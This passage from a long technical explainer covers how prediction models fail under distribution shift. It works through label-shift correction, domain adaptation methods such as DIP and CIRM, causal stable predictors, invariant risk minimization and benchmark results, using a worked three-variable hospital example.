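0.02w₁ + 0.855w₀ = 0.65

The solution is w₁ = 4 and w₀ = 2/3, so 40% of the new patients are ill. If a well-calibrated model used to give a patient a 20% chance of illness, that chance is now 60%. Multiplying each probability by its ratio gives 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for ill and 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.533 for not ill, and 0.8 is 60% of their sum. Lipton and colleagues retrain the classifier with each old case weighted by the ratio for its class.

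A forerunner of this calculation appeared in epidemiology in 1966. Lipton and colleagues add proofs that the estimate converges to the truth and a bound on its error. The bound shrinks with more old and new cases but grows when the classifier barely separates the classes. In the example, an error of one percentage point in the share of flagged patients changes the estimated illness rate by 1.3 points. If the classifier flagged 30% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, the same error would change the estimate by 10 points.

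In experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, the estimates were accurate and the corrected classifiers were usually better. But the researchers created every shift by resampling the classes, which guaranteed that the assumption about P(X | Y) held, so the experiments can't show how often it holds in practice.

### When the estimate is wrong

Forcing breaks that assumption for any model that uses C. The same method works for a numerical outcome if averages replace the confusion matrix. In the original data, the average of (C + Z)/2 among cases with severity Y is 3Y/4, so a tester can estimate the new mean of Y by dividing the average prediction by 3/4. After resampling to a mean of 3, the average prediction is 2.25, which correctly gives an estimate of 3. After forcing, the average prediction is 1.5 and the estimate is 2. With the cause-only predictor, the estimate after forcing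 is 0, so the tester would see no shift. With the effect-only predictor, the estimate is 3 after either resampling or forcing.

In the pneumonia example, if the model uses the patient's age as well as the X-ray and the January outbreak mainly affects young people, P(age | pneumonia) changes, so the estimate will be inaccurate.

Lipton and colleagues propose a check that reweights the old cases by the estimated ratios and compares their features with those of the new cases. If label shift is the only change, the two should match, apart from sampling error. In the forced example, old cases reweighted to an average severity of 2 would have an average C of 1 and an average Z of 2. The new cases have averages of 0 and 3, so the check correctly fails.

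The check requires more information than the estimate used. If we only know whether each patient was flagged, almost any share of flagged patients is consistent with some illness rate. The exceptions are shares that imply an impossible rate. If the classifier in the example above flagged only 3% of the new patients, which is below its usual false alarm rate among healthy patients, the estimated illness rate would be negative.

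Sometimes even the full distribution of the features isn't enough to determine how much the outcome shifted. *Domain adaptation under structural causal models* (Chen and Bühlmann, 2020) gives an example in which a single feature X equals 2Y plus noise, and the average of X rises from 0 to 3. The average of Y may have risen by 1.5, it may have risen by 1 while something else raised X by 1, or it may have stayed the same while something else raised X by 3. All three explanations predict the same distribution of X but different values of Y for a given X. No method can choose between them without further assumptions or outcomes measured after the shift.

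### Matching features across environments

Chen and Bühlmann study domain adaptation, learning from labelled data in old environments and unlabelled data in a new one. A popular approach is to look for features, or combinations of features, that have the same distribution in both. The simplest version they analyse is a form of domain invariant projection (DIP). It considers only linear rules whose average prediction is the same in the old and new data, and picks the one with the lowest error in the old data.

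Their theory covers linear systems in which the environments add different constants to the equations. If all the features are effects of Y, adding a constant to Y produces pure label shift, because Y has no observed causes whose relationship to it could change. Forcing and resampling are then equivalent. They work out three small examples in full.

| Causal direction | What shifts | Least squares on old data | DIP | Best possible linear rule |
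|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features cause Y | Features | 0.2 | 16.333 | 0.2 |
| Y causes features | Features | 2.6 | 0.086 | 0.04 |
| Y causes features | Features and Y | 0.2 | 4.066 | 0.04 |

DIP works well in the middle row. If Y has not shifted, a good rule should give the same average prediction as before, so the matching requirement cancels the shift in the features. Chen and Bühlmann prove that in this setting DIP's error in the new environment equals its error in the old one, however large the shift. The error of ordinary least squares grows with the square of the shift.

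When Y shifts, the average prediction should change too, but matching prevents this. In the last row, the average of Y falls from 1 to −1. One feature rises as Y rises and the other falls as Y rises, and the environment also lowers both features by 2. The two effects cancel for the second feature, so its distribution stays the same. DIP therefore relies on that feature alone and still predicts an average of 1. This bias of 2 adds 4 to its error. In general, a change of Δ in the average of Y adds Δ² to the error of DIP.

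Matching fails in the first row for a related reason. If the features cause Y, shifting the features shifts Y, so the predictions should shift too.

### Using stable features to correct the match

To handle shifts in Y, Chen and Bühlmann propose conditional invariant residual matching (CIRM). It builds on an existing method, the conditional invariance penalty (CIP), which uses several labelled environments to find a combination of features whose average, given Y, is the same in all of them. CIRM uses this combination as a stand-in for Y, subtracts from each feature the part the stand-in accounts for, and applies the matching requirement to what is left.

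In a version of the example without C, Y also affects a second laboratory reading, W = Y + N_W, with the same noise variance as Z. Labelled data from several hospitals show that the machine measuring W is calibrated differently across hospitals, while Z is reliable. At a new hospital, the average severity is 3 instead of 0 and the machine reads 3 too low, so W averages 0, as it did at a correctly calibrated old hospital.

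This leads DIP to use W alone, so it predicts an average severity of 0 and has an error of 9.667. CIRM uses Z as the stand-in for Y and computes W − Z, which averaged 0 at the old hospital and averages −3 at the new one. That change reveals the faulty machine, so CIRM gives W no weight and predicts 2Z/3, with an error of 1.667.

CIRM removes only part of the effect of the shift in Y. DIP adds Δ² to the error, while CIRM adds Δ²/D², where D is the factor by which CIRM's features reduce the error of predicting Y in the old environment. Here Δ is 3 and D is 2/0.667 = 3, so CIRM adds 1. This extra error comes from shrinkage towards the old mean, and the label-shift correction would remove it, reducing the error to 0.667.

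The guarantee for CIRM requires at least two labelled environments and some combination of features that none of the shifts affect. The shifts in the new environment's features must be combinations of shifts seen before. In 100 simulations with 20 features and 14 labelled environments, a version of CIRM that averages over environments outperformed least squares on the pooled data about 95% of the time. Without any stable features, it did so in only 64% of simulations.

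CIRM also predicts poorly when some features are causes of Y and others are effects. In one of Chen and Bühlmann's examples, its error is 1, compared with 0.1 for pooled least squares and 0 for the true causal rule. They suggest first regressing Y and its effects on the known causes, then applying CIRM to the residuals. In other simulations, this increased how often CIRM beat pooled least squares from 64 to 96 times out of 100. The remedy assumes that Y still depends on its causes in the same way, so it would not help after forcing.

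In an experiment on handwritten digits, Chen and Bühlmann covered parts of the images and removed 80% of the images of six digits from the new environment. DIP did worse than ordinary training on the pooled data, and CIRM did better, as the theory predicts. They also predicted star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews, treating each product category as an environment. Nobody knew which mechanisms differed between categories, and DIP, CIP and CIRM beat pooled least squares in only one of the new categories. But when they used 20 to 60 labelled reviews from the new category to choose among the methods, the chosen method never did worse than pooled least squares and sometimes did better. A few outcomes from the new environment may therefore help more than a sophisticated method based on a guess about the shift.

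### Label shift in only some of the features

In real data, a shift in Y often comes with other changes. *Towards causality-aware predictions in static anticausal machine learning tasks* (Chaibub Neto, 2020) considers selection that acts jointly on Y and a confounder (a variable that affects both Y and the features). For example, age may affect both the severity of an illness and its symptoms, and one clinic may recruit mostly old patients with severe illness and young patients with mild illness. The mix of ages at each severity then differs from that at other clinics, so P(symptoms | severity) differs too.

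Adding an arrow from C to Z in the three-variable model gives Z = C + Y + N_Z. In the original data, patients with a severity of 2 have an average C of 1 and an average reading of 3. If a clinic selects its patients so that C and Y are unrelated, the average reading at the same severity is 2. Chaibub Neto recommends estimating the confounder's effect on each feature and subtracting it. Here that gives Z − C = Y + N_Z, which depends on severity in the same way in both groups of patients. He shows that the new patients' data must be corrected as well as the training data, so the confounder must be recorded for them too.

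A developer can also assume label shift for only part of the information in X. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) develops this idea. A conditionally invariant component is a function of the features, and its distribution given Y is the same in all the old environments and in the new one. A classifier based on these components has a stable confusion matrix, so the developer can estimate the new P(Y) as before, even if P(X | Y) has changed for the other features.

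The developer has to find these components by comparing labelled environments, and the comparison can only reveal instability under the kinds of changes those environments contain. If the old hospitals differ only by resampling, P(C | Y) is the same in all of them, and C looks as stable as Z. Forcing Y at a new hospital would then invalidate the estimate, and the developer could not have detected this risk from the old data. If Y was already forced at one of the old hospitals, the comparison would exclude C.

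Wu and colleagues also use the stable components to detect when other methods fail. A stable classifier has the same error rate within each class at every hospital, so the developer can use the estimated P(Y) to calculate its overall error rate at a new hospital without knowing any of the patients' diagnoses. Suppose this rate is 10%, and a second classifier disagrees with the stable one on 40% of the new patients. The second classifier must be wrong on at least 30% of them.

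Wu and colleagues pay particular attention to label-flipping features, whose correlation with the outcome has opposite signs in the old and new environments. For example, two hospitals may each take half of their X-rays with a portable scanner, but one uses it mainly for patients with pneumonia and the other mainly for patients without pneumonia. Because the share of portable scans is the same at both, a method such as DIP may treat the scanner as a reliable feature. Their method, JointDIP, instead matches the joint distribution of the features and the stable components across environments. If a certain shadow on the lung is a stable component, portable scans go with the shadow at one hospital and with its absence at the other, so the joint distributions differ and the scanner no longer appears reliable.

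## What does changing the mechanism behind an input feature reveal?

The two hospitals in the portable-scanner example differ in the mechanism behind one feature, the type of scanner. Pneumonia has the same causes at both, but scanner type depends on the disease in opposite ways. This kind of difference changes P(Y | all features) but not the outcome mechanism, so a model's error can change only if the model uses the altered feature or something downstream of it.

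Machine-learning papers often call such features spurious. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) avoid the word for features that the outcome causes, because these features really are linked to the outcome. For example, a laboratory reading that rises with severity is good evidence of severity as long as the machine that produces the reading works the same way.

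### Cutting and reversing the link

In the three-variable model, this kind of intervention replaces the equation Z = Y + N_Z. The table gives the mean squared errors of the three fitted predictors under the original equation and four altered ones. The last column shows the best rule a developer could fit to C and Z after the change.

| Change | Equation for Z | Cause-only | Two-feature | Effect-only | Best new rule |
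|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Y + N_Z | 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 | (C + Z)/2 |
| More noise | Y + 2N_Z | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 0.8C + 0.2Z |
| Higher mean | 2 + Y + N_Z | 1 | 1.5 | 2.444 | (C + Z)/2 − 1 |
| Link cut | N_Z | 1 | 1.5 | 2.444 | C |
| Link reversed | −Y + N_Z | 1 | 3.5 | 6 | (C − Z)/2 |

The cause-only predictor's error stays at 1 because none of these changes affects C or Y. With the link cut, the two-feature predictor misses Y by C/2 + N_Y − N_Z/2, whose mean square is 1/4 + 1 + 1/4 = 1.5. The effect-only predictor's error now exceeds 2, the error from always predicting 0.

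After a reversal, severe cases have low readings. The −C in Z cancels the C in (C + Z)/2, so the prediction no longer depends on C. Z still carries as much information as before, and refitting the model would bring the error back to 0.5. The old model does badly because it gives Z the wrong sign.

### What ordinary stress tests change

Practical stress tests mostly add noise or move an average, for example by blurring, brightening or rotating an image, or by adding random error to a measurement. These changes are easy to make because the tester can treat every case alike without knowing its outcome. In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) distinguish diversity shifts, in which an attribute takes new values, such as new angles of rotation, from correlation shifts, in which the attribute's link to the label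 changes.

Adding noise to Z or shifting its mean reveals that a model uses Z. For any rule aC + bZ, raising the variance of N_Z from 1 to v adds b²(v − 1) to the error, and moving the mean of Z by m adds b²m². But you can't identify the change from the size of the error. Raising the mean by 2 happens to produce the same errors as cutting the link. Subtracting 2 from every reading repairs the model after the offset, but no adjustment makes Z useful after the link is cut.

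A noise test can also badly understate the danger. Suppose a model averages 100 readings, each equal to Y plus its own noise, much as an image model can pick up a colour from thousands of pixels. Its error is about 0.01. Raising the noise variance of every reading from 1 to 4 increases the error only to 0.04, because the noise averages out. Reversing the link between Y and every reading increases it to about 8.

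A tester can imitate a cut by shuffling the Z column, so that each patient gets another patient's reading. The errors are then 1, 2 and 3.333, higher than in the table because the shuffled readings keep their original variance of 3. The tester also needs the outcomes to imitate a reversal, because the severe cases have to get low readings.

Shuffling C would also raise the error of any model that uses C. These tests show which features a model relies on, but not which of them are unsafe to rely on, because that depends on which mechanisms might change.

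### Stable predictors when the changing mechanism is known

For the pneumonia patients with asthma, we know that the hospital's policy on who goes to intensive care might change. In a causal graph, arrows run from asthma to intensive care and from intensive care to death, and a new admission policy changes the first arrow. Subbaswamy and colleagues give a graphical rule for finding predictors that are stable under such changes. The predictor P(Y | S) is stable if the mechanism of Y is stable and no open path between Y and the features in S contains an arrow that may change.

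Whether a path is open depends on which variables the model uses. If B is in the middle of a chain (A → B → D) or a fork (A ← B → D), using B as a feature closes the path. If both arrows point into B (A → B ← D), the path is closed unless the model uses B or an effect of B. If the model has no data on intensive care, the path from asthma to death through intensive care is open and contains the changing arrow, so P(death | pneumonia, asthma) is unstable. Adding intensive care as a feature closes this path.

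A predictor with no features would also satisfy this rule as literally stated, even though a new admission policy can change the overall death rate. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) uses a version of the rule that avoids this problem. For each mechanism that may change, it adds a node to the graph with an arrow to the variable that mechanism produces. A predictor is stable if Y is independent of all the added nodes, given the predictor's features.

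Sometimes no useful set of features is stable. In one example, a model diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking, which the records omit, causes both lung cancer and heart disease, so doctors give smokers aspirin. Aspirin also relieves chest pain. The prescription policy varies between hospitals. Using either aspirin or pain as a feature opens a path from that policy to cancer through smoking, so only the empty set of features is stable.

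Their solution, graph surgery, predicts as though someone had assigned aspirin from outside, which removes the arrow from smoking to aspirin. The probability of cancer given pain and aspirin is then proportional to

P(cancer) · P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of patients have cancer. Among patients who take aspirin, 60% of those with cancer and 10% of those without it have pain. For a patient who takes aspirin and has pain, the formula gives a 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09) = 40% chance of cancer, where 0.06 is 0.1 × 0.6 and 0.09 is 0.9 × 0.1. Aspirin still helps to interpret the pain, but no longer counts as a sign of smoking. The developer must know the causal graph to use this method, and hidden variables can make it impossible to calculate the necessary probabilities from the data.

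### The price of leaving a feature out

A stable predictor gives up information that would often have been useful. If the new equation is Z = kY + N_Z, the error of the two-feature predictor is

[(1 − k)² + (2 − k)² + 1] / 4

This error is below the cause-only predictor's error of 1 for any k between about 0.38 and 2.62, so the link can lose more than half its strength before using Z makes predictions worse than leaving it out. If k varies across hospitals with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ, the average error is (1 + σ²)/2. The two-feature predictor is then better on average if σ is below 1, although its worst-case error has no limit.

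Subbaswamy and colleagues, whose paper gave the pneumonia example, found the same trade-off in data on hourly bicycle rentals. They treated the four seasons as environments and trained two models on one season at a time. The full model used all the weather features, while the stable model used only humidity and wind speed, which a search for invariant features had selected. In the training season, the full model had a median error of 37 and the stable model 41. In the other seasons, the averages were 51 and 58, so the full model was still better on average, but its errors there spanned a range of 105, compared with 35 for the stable model.

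The search for stable features used some data from every season, which a developer preparing for an unknown environment would not have. Nobody knew which mechanisms changed between seasons, so the result can't be attributed to a change in feature mechanisms alone.

### Invariant risk minimization

Graph surgery requires a graph, and ICP requires a list of features that could be causes. A developer working with images has neither, because pixels do not cause the label. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learns to recognise cows by the green pasture behind them and fails on photographs of cows at the beach. If 80% of cows stand in pasture in one set of photographs and 90% in another, the difference is a clue that the background is not a stable sign of a cow.

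Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), learns a representation Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a final predictor w that uses those features. With Rᵉ for the average error in environment e, IRM solves

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,  
subject to: in every training environment e, no other w has a lower Rᵉ with the same Φ

The constraint excludes a representation if different environments would need different final predictors. Because this problem is very hard to solve, the practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at 1 and replaces the constraint with a penalty:

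minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) in w, at w = 1)² ]

The slope shows whether multiplying every prediction by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error. For squared error, the slope is zero exactly when the product of prediction and error averages to zero. λ sets the weight of this penalty.

Suppose three training hospitals have link strengths k of 1, 0.5 and 0. Ordinary least squares on the pooled data gives roughly 0.84C + 0.32Z, which has an error of 2.06 at a new hospital where the link is reversed. With a large enough λ, IRM gives C, because it is the only linear rule, apart from always predicting 0, with zero penalty at every training hospital. C has an error of 1 at the new hospital.

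Colored MNIST was the main demonstration on images. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. They trained on the more similar pair of environments described earlier, in which colour disagrees with the label in 10% and 20% of images. In the test environment, it disagrees in 90%. Colour alone is therefore right 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test, while shape alone can reach 75% in both. Ordinary training got about 17% accuracy in the test, and IRM got about 67%.

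### How many environments does it need?

If only two training hospitals are available, with link strengths of 1 and 0, the rule (C + Z)/2 now also has no penalty at either one. No rescaling would improve it, even at the hospital where Z is pure noise. Its errors of 0.5 and 1.5 add up to 2, the same total as for C, so IRM does not favor C. For any two strengths that are not exact opposites, some rule that uses Z ties with C in this way.

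Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear models. The guarantee requires d − r + d/r sufficiently varied environments, where d is the number of input features and r is the dimension of the representation. For two features and a one-dimensional representation, that is three environments. They call the theorem pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

Rosenfeld and colleagues found a sharper threshold in a model with a yes-or-no outcome, in which some features have a fixed relation to the outcome and others, the environmental features, have a relation that varies. In the linear case, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more environments than environmental features. Otherwise, a predictor that uses environmental features satisfies the constraint and has a lower training error, so IRM prefers it. (The three-variable regression is slightly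 more demanding, with one such feature and a need for three environments.)

For example, suppose two machines measure a disease. At hospital A, the first machine's reading averages 2 for ill patients and −2 for healthy ones, and the second machine doesn't respond to the disease. At hospital B, it is the other way round. If both readings have the same noise at both hospitals, their sum has the same relation to the disease at both. IRM would therefore keep the sum, which would be useless at a third hospital where neither machine responds.

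Colored MNIST has one environmental feature, the colour, and two training environments, so it meets the threshold for linear models. Ordinary photographs can differ in lighting, background, camera and many other features, and few datasets have enough environments to meet the threshold for all of them.

More environments may not be enough if the representation is nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model with a tiny IRM penalty that matches the ideal invariant predictor on nearly all training cases and matches an ordinarily trained model everywhere else. In a new environment far enough from all the training ones, it behaves like the ordinarily trained model on nearly every case, and if the correlations reverse there, it is almost always wrong. The theorem proves that IRM's objective can't rule out such a model, but not that training would find it.

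### What the practical penalty misses

A separate weakness of IRMv1 is that its penalty can allow predictors that the original IRM constraint excludes. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows this by reducing Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour.

Suppose the label is 1 or −1, and shape disagrees with it in 10% of cases instead of 25%. When shape indicates 1, a rule outputs 0.96 if colour also indicates 1 and 0.29 if colour indicates −1. When shape indicates −1, it outputs −0.96 if colour also indicates −1 and −0.29 if colour indicates 1. Up to rounding, the product of prediction and error averages zero however often colour disagrees with the label. The penalty is therefore zero in every environment that differs only in how often colour disagrees, and adding more such environments would not help.

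| Colour disagrees with the label | Error using shape alone | Error of the rule above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (training) | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 20% (training) | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 90% (test) | 0.36 | 0.76 |

IRMv1 would select this rule over shape alone because its training errors are lower. The original constraint excludes it because the average label among cases with an output of 0.96 differs between environments. The rule always makes the same yes-or-no decision as shape alone, so only its confidence is worse. No rule of this form exists if label noise is above about 15%, which may be one reason the original experiment, which used 25% noise, didn't reveal the problem.

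*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a different condition, that the model's average output for each label should be the same in every environment. On one version of Colored MNIST, a model trained with this condition had a test loss of 0.64, compared with 1.44 for ordinary training and 0.58 for a model that ignored colour. IRMv1 had a loss of 0.69 with either of two optimisation methods. A model that always gives both labels a probability of 50% also has a loss of 0.69, so IRMv1 had avoided relying on colour without learning much from the shape.

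### Does it beat ordinary training?

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark that tests every method with the same datasets, tuning effort and rules for choosing the final model. No method beat ordinary training by a significant margin on these datasets, though the paper does not claim that improvement is impossible.

*On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) lists results from DomainBed's official repository. Across six datasets, ordinary training averaged 70.9% and IRM 70.6%. On Colored MNIST, ordinary training scored 51.5% and IRM 52.0%.

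Those last two figures can't be compared directly with the 17%, because DomainBed uses each environment in turn as the test and averages the results. In two of the three rounds, the training data include the environment with the reversed colours, so colour has little overall relation to the label and ordinary training learns shape. A model that reached 75% in those two rounds and 10% in the third would average 53%. IRM's 52.0% therefore suggests that it, too, relied on colour in the third round.

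Model selection probably contributes to this. If the validation data come from the training environments, a model that uses colour can score 85% and one that uses shape at most 75%, so selecting by validation score favours the model that uses colour.

Some negative results occur simply because the training environments contain no evidence against relying on a feature. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran IRM's published code on a different version of coloured MNIST and found no improvement over ordinary training. Each label had two colours, whose proportions varied between environments. If the labels shared no colours, as the description suggests, colour predicted the label perfectly in every training environment.

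*ERM++* (2023) strengthened the case for ordinary training by reporting that a more carefully tuned version beat all recent methods on DomainBed.

These benchmark results are consistent with the calculations for the three-variable model. If feature mechanisms vary only moderately, using Z gives a lower error than dropping it, so we should not expect a method that drops Z to do better on average. IRM may do better in environments where a link disappears or reverses. Even there, its guarantee requires many environments, and IRMv1 may not enforce the constraint that the guarantee depends on. A developer who uses IRM should still test the finished model on data with the suspect link reversed.

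### Different relationships need different constraints

Another reply to the benchmark results is that many of the methods enforced the wrong kind of invariance for the data. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) considers nuisance factors, such as lighting, that affect the input but do not cause the outcome. Their association with the outcome varies between environments. Wang and Veitch show that the kind of invariance a method should enforce depends on the causal structure.

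| Structure | Example | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome causes the input | Diagnosing an eye disease from a photograph of the retina | P(representation given Y) |
| The input includes causes and effects of the outcome | Predicting disease from many medical tests | P(Y given representation) |
| A hidden factor affects both the outcome and the nuisance factor | Predicting whether readers find a review helpful | P(representation) |

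IRM is a relaxed version of the condition for inputs that include causes and effects. The DIP method in the previous section matches the distribution of the representation, so it suits the review example, where cheerful readers may write cheerful reviews and give generous ratings. Even with the right representation, this example may have no stable predictor, because the hidden factor, cheerfulness, can change how the text relates to the rating.

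In the eye-disease example, IRM fails if the disease is more common at some clinics than at others. Wang and Veitch show that this can be fixed by reweighting the cases so that every environment has the same P(Y). They add that users of IRM routinely do this, often without reporting it, and that the toy example in the original IRM paper depends on it. They also point out that in many benchmark tasks the outcome causes the inputs, but the comparisons often leave out the methods suited to that structure.

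Data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its inputs, can work for all three structures. If a developer could generate each retinal photograph under every kind of lighting and require the same representation for all versions, the model could not use lighting. In practice, developers do not know all the nuisance factors, and an alteration may also change the outcome, since a bird of a different colour may be a different species.

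Kaur and colleagues studied datasets in which several attributes shift at once. Their Col+Rot-MNIST combines colour, whose link to the label changes between environments, with rotation, which varies independently of the label. In their analysis, the causal features, meaning the part of the image that determines the label, should be independent of any attribute unrelated to the label, such as rotation. When the label causes an attribute, such as colour, the causal features should be independent of that attribute among cases with the same label.

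The three-variable model shows why the second condition has to compare cases with the same outcome. C and Z have a correlation of 0.58 because both are related to Y, so a method that required a representation unrelated to Z would reject C. But among patients with the same severity, C and Z are independent.

If a hidden variable causes both the outcome and the attribute, comparing cases with the same outcome is wrong. Suppose severity is Y = C + H + N_Y, where H is the hidden variable, and the attribute A depends on H but not on C. C and A are unrelated overall, but among patients with the same severity, those with a high C tend to have a low H, so C and A are related. Kaur and colleagues prove that no single independence condition is valid for every kind of relationship, so any method that always enforces the same one will fail on some datasets.

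In their own method, CACM, the developer specifies how each attribute relates to the label, and CACM enforces the corresponding condition for each attribute. The table gives the test accuracies on MNIST.

| Method | Colour shifts | Rotation shifts | Both shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.9% | 61.9% | 25.2% |
| IRM | 50.0% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| CACM | 70.4% | 62.4% | 54.1% |

When both colour and rotation shifted, all 14 existing methods compared with ordinary training did worse than guessing between the two labels. CACM came close to the 75% limit when only colour shifted, but its 54.1% accuracy when both shifted was only slightly better than guessing. All methods did about equally well when only rotation shifted.

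The choice of condition affected accuracy in a test on photographs of toys under different lighting. Lighting depended on the type of toy, and the environments also contained different toys. Requiring independence from lighting among cases with the same label and environment gave an accuracy of 85.4%. Accuracy was 79.7% when cases were matched only on label, 76.2% when they were matched only on environment, and 72.7% when they were matched on neither.

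CACM uses the recorded attributes and the developer's knowledge of how they arose, information that the other methods usually lack. It can't remove the influence of an attribute that nobody recorded. As in many studies of these datasets, the researchers chose the final models using validation data that followed the test distribution, so the accuracies are probably higher than a developer could expect in an unknown environment.

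## What happens when the mechanism of the outcome itself changes?

A model that predicts Y from its causes stays accurate when the mechanisms of the features change, but only as long as the mechanism that produces Y stays the same. If the mechanism for Y changes, predictions from its causes can be wrong, and a model that predicts Y from one of its effects may do better.

ICP assumes that the mechanism of Y doesn't change, because otherwise the direct causes of Y could fail its invariance test. Peters and colleagues think users can often verify that nobody intervened on Y, as they could with the yeast data because they knew which gene each strain lacked. Hospitals rarely have a record of which variables were intervened on. In *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response*, Du and Xiang (2022) argue that without a carefully designed experiment, it is reasonable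 to assume that every variable has changed somewhat, especially the outcome.

### Treatments and definitions

Suppose C is a patient's risk, measured from the average, and a hospital starts giving a preventive drug in proportion to risk. Each extra unit of C brings enough of the drug to lower the severity of the illness by 2. The equation for severity was Y = C + N_Y and is now

Y = C − 2C + N_Y = −C + N_Y

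so the patients at highest risk have the mildest illness.

If the records included the dose T, the equation Y = C − T + N_Y would hold before and after the new policy, and {C, T} would be an invariant set. Recording intensive care helped in the same way with the pneumonia patients with asthma. A change in how doctors treat patients can therefore look like a change in the outcome mechanism when the data omit the treatment.

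A new definition of the outcome changes only what staff write down. If a hospital adopts a severity scale that runs two units higher, the recorded outcome rises by 2, but the laboratory reading Z still depends on the actual illness. The table gives the mean squared errors of the three original predictors under this change and under changes to the illness itself.

| Change | Cause-only | Two-feature | Effect-only |
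|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| Weaker link, Y = 0.5C + N_Y | 1.25 | 0.563 | 0.583 |
| Link reversed, Y = −C + N_Y | 5 | 1.5 | 0.667 |
| Stronger link, Y = 3C + N_Y | 5 | 1.5 | 1.556 |
| Higher baseline, Y = 2 + C + N_Y | 5 | 1.5 | 1.111 |
| New scale, staff record Y + 2 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.667 |

When the illness itself becomes more severe, Z rises with it, so the two predictors that use Z partly adjust. When only the scale changes, Z stays the same, so using it gives little protection. The hospital also couldn't detect the new scale from C and Z, because their joint distribution hasn't changed.

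### The reversed link

After the reversal, the cause-only predictor misses Y by −2C + N_Y, so its mean squared error is 4 + 1 = 5. This is worse than always predicting 0, which has an error of 2. Z is now −C + N_Y + N_Z, so the C in the two-feature predictor (C + Z)/2 cancels, leaving (N_Y + N_Z)/2. This misses Y by −C + (N_Y − N_Z)/2, which gives an error of 1.5. The effect-only predictor's error is still 0.667 because the joint distribution of Y and Z has not changed.

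A hospital can't detect the reversal by looking at each variable separately, because C still has variance 1, Y has variance 2 and Z has variance 3. But the covariance of C and Z has changed from 1 to −1, so a hospital that tracks both can detect the reversal before it knows any outcomes. If it doesn't measure Z, its unlabelled data consist only of C, and it can't detect the reversal from them.

The flip shows that something changed, but not which mechanism. If the laboratory reading had reversed instead, with Z = −Y + N_Z and the original equation for Y, the joint distribution of C and Z would be the same. But the best predictor of Y would be (Z − C)/2 in the first case and (C − Z)/2 in the second, so the two explanations lead to opposite predictions.

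With unlimited data from before and after the reversal of Y, the invariance test gives these results.

| Feature set | Best predictor and its error, original | Best predictor and its error, Y reversed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0, error 2 | 0, error 2 | Kept |
| {C} | C, error 1 | −C, error 1 | Rejected |
| {Z} | 2Z/3, error 0.667 | 2Z/3, error 0.667 | Kept |
| {C, Z} | (C + Z)/2, error 0.5 | (Z − C)/2, error 0.5 | Rejected |

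ICP reports no causes, and the same sets pass as when somebody forces Y to N(0, 2).

The errors match in every row and only the coefficients of C show the change, so the choice of test matters. With equal numbers of cases from the two environments, a regression on the pooled data gives C a coefficient of 0. The residuals then have the same mean and variance in both environments, so the faster of ICP's two tests keeps all four sets. The Chow test compares an error of 5 with an error of 1 for {C}, and 1.5 with 0.5 for {C, Z}, so it rejects both sets.

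### The value of knowing the environment

A developer with equal amounts of data from both environments might want one rule that works in either. The best linear rule is 2Z/3, which uses only the effect. Putting any weight on C would help in one environment but hurt more in the other.

| Features available | Best fixed linear rule, error | Best rule if told the environment, error |
|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | 1 |
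| C and Z | 0.667 | 0.5 |

Knowing the environment halves the error when C is the only feature. This knowledge helps less when Z is available, because Z reflects the illness however C affects it.

Even without the environment as an input, a nonlinear rule can do slightly better by inferring it separately for each patient. If C and Z have the same sign, the patient probably comes from the original environment. The best rule of this kind is Z/2 + (C/2) tanh(CZ/2), where tanh runs from −1 to 1. Its error is about 0.6.

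### What ICP does when Y has changed

Peters and colleagues prove that no feature set is invariant after an intervention on the outcome Y, unless effects happen to cancel out. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) should therefore return no features.

The reversal is an exception to this result because coefficients of 1 and −1 happen to give Y the same variance. With a coefficient of −0.9, the variance of Y would be 1.81 instead of 2, and the empty set and {Z} would fail too, given enough data. But it would take more than 3,000 cases per environment to reject the empty set four times out of five at the 5% level.

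In small samples, ICP can return false causes instead of an empty set. Du, Xiang and Soloveychik (2023), in *Identifying Direct Causes using Intervened Target Variable*, simulated 200 datasets with five environments of 300 cases each. They varied the baseline of Y and the coefficients of all its direct causes between environments. ICP never recovered the correct set of causes, and its answer was free of false causes in only 30.5% of the datasets. When some features shifted as well, that share was 43.5%.

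The three-variable model can be used to illustrate how these false causes might arise. Suppose the baseline of Y rises by 0.5 and each environment has 200 cases. A 5% test for a difference in the mean residual would reject the empty set, {C} and {C, Z} more than 90% of the time. It would reject {Z} only about half the time, because Z rises with Y and accounts for most of the change. If {Z} is the only set not rejected, ICP reports Z as a cause of Y, although Z is an effect of Y.

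### Allowing a few bad environments

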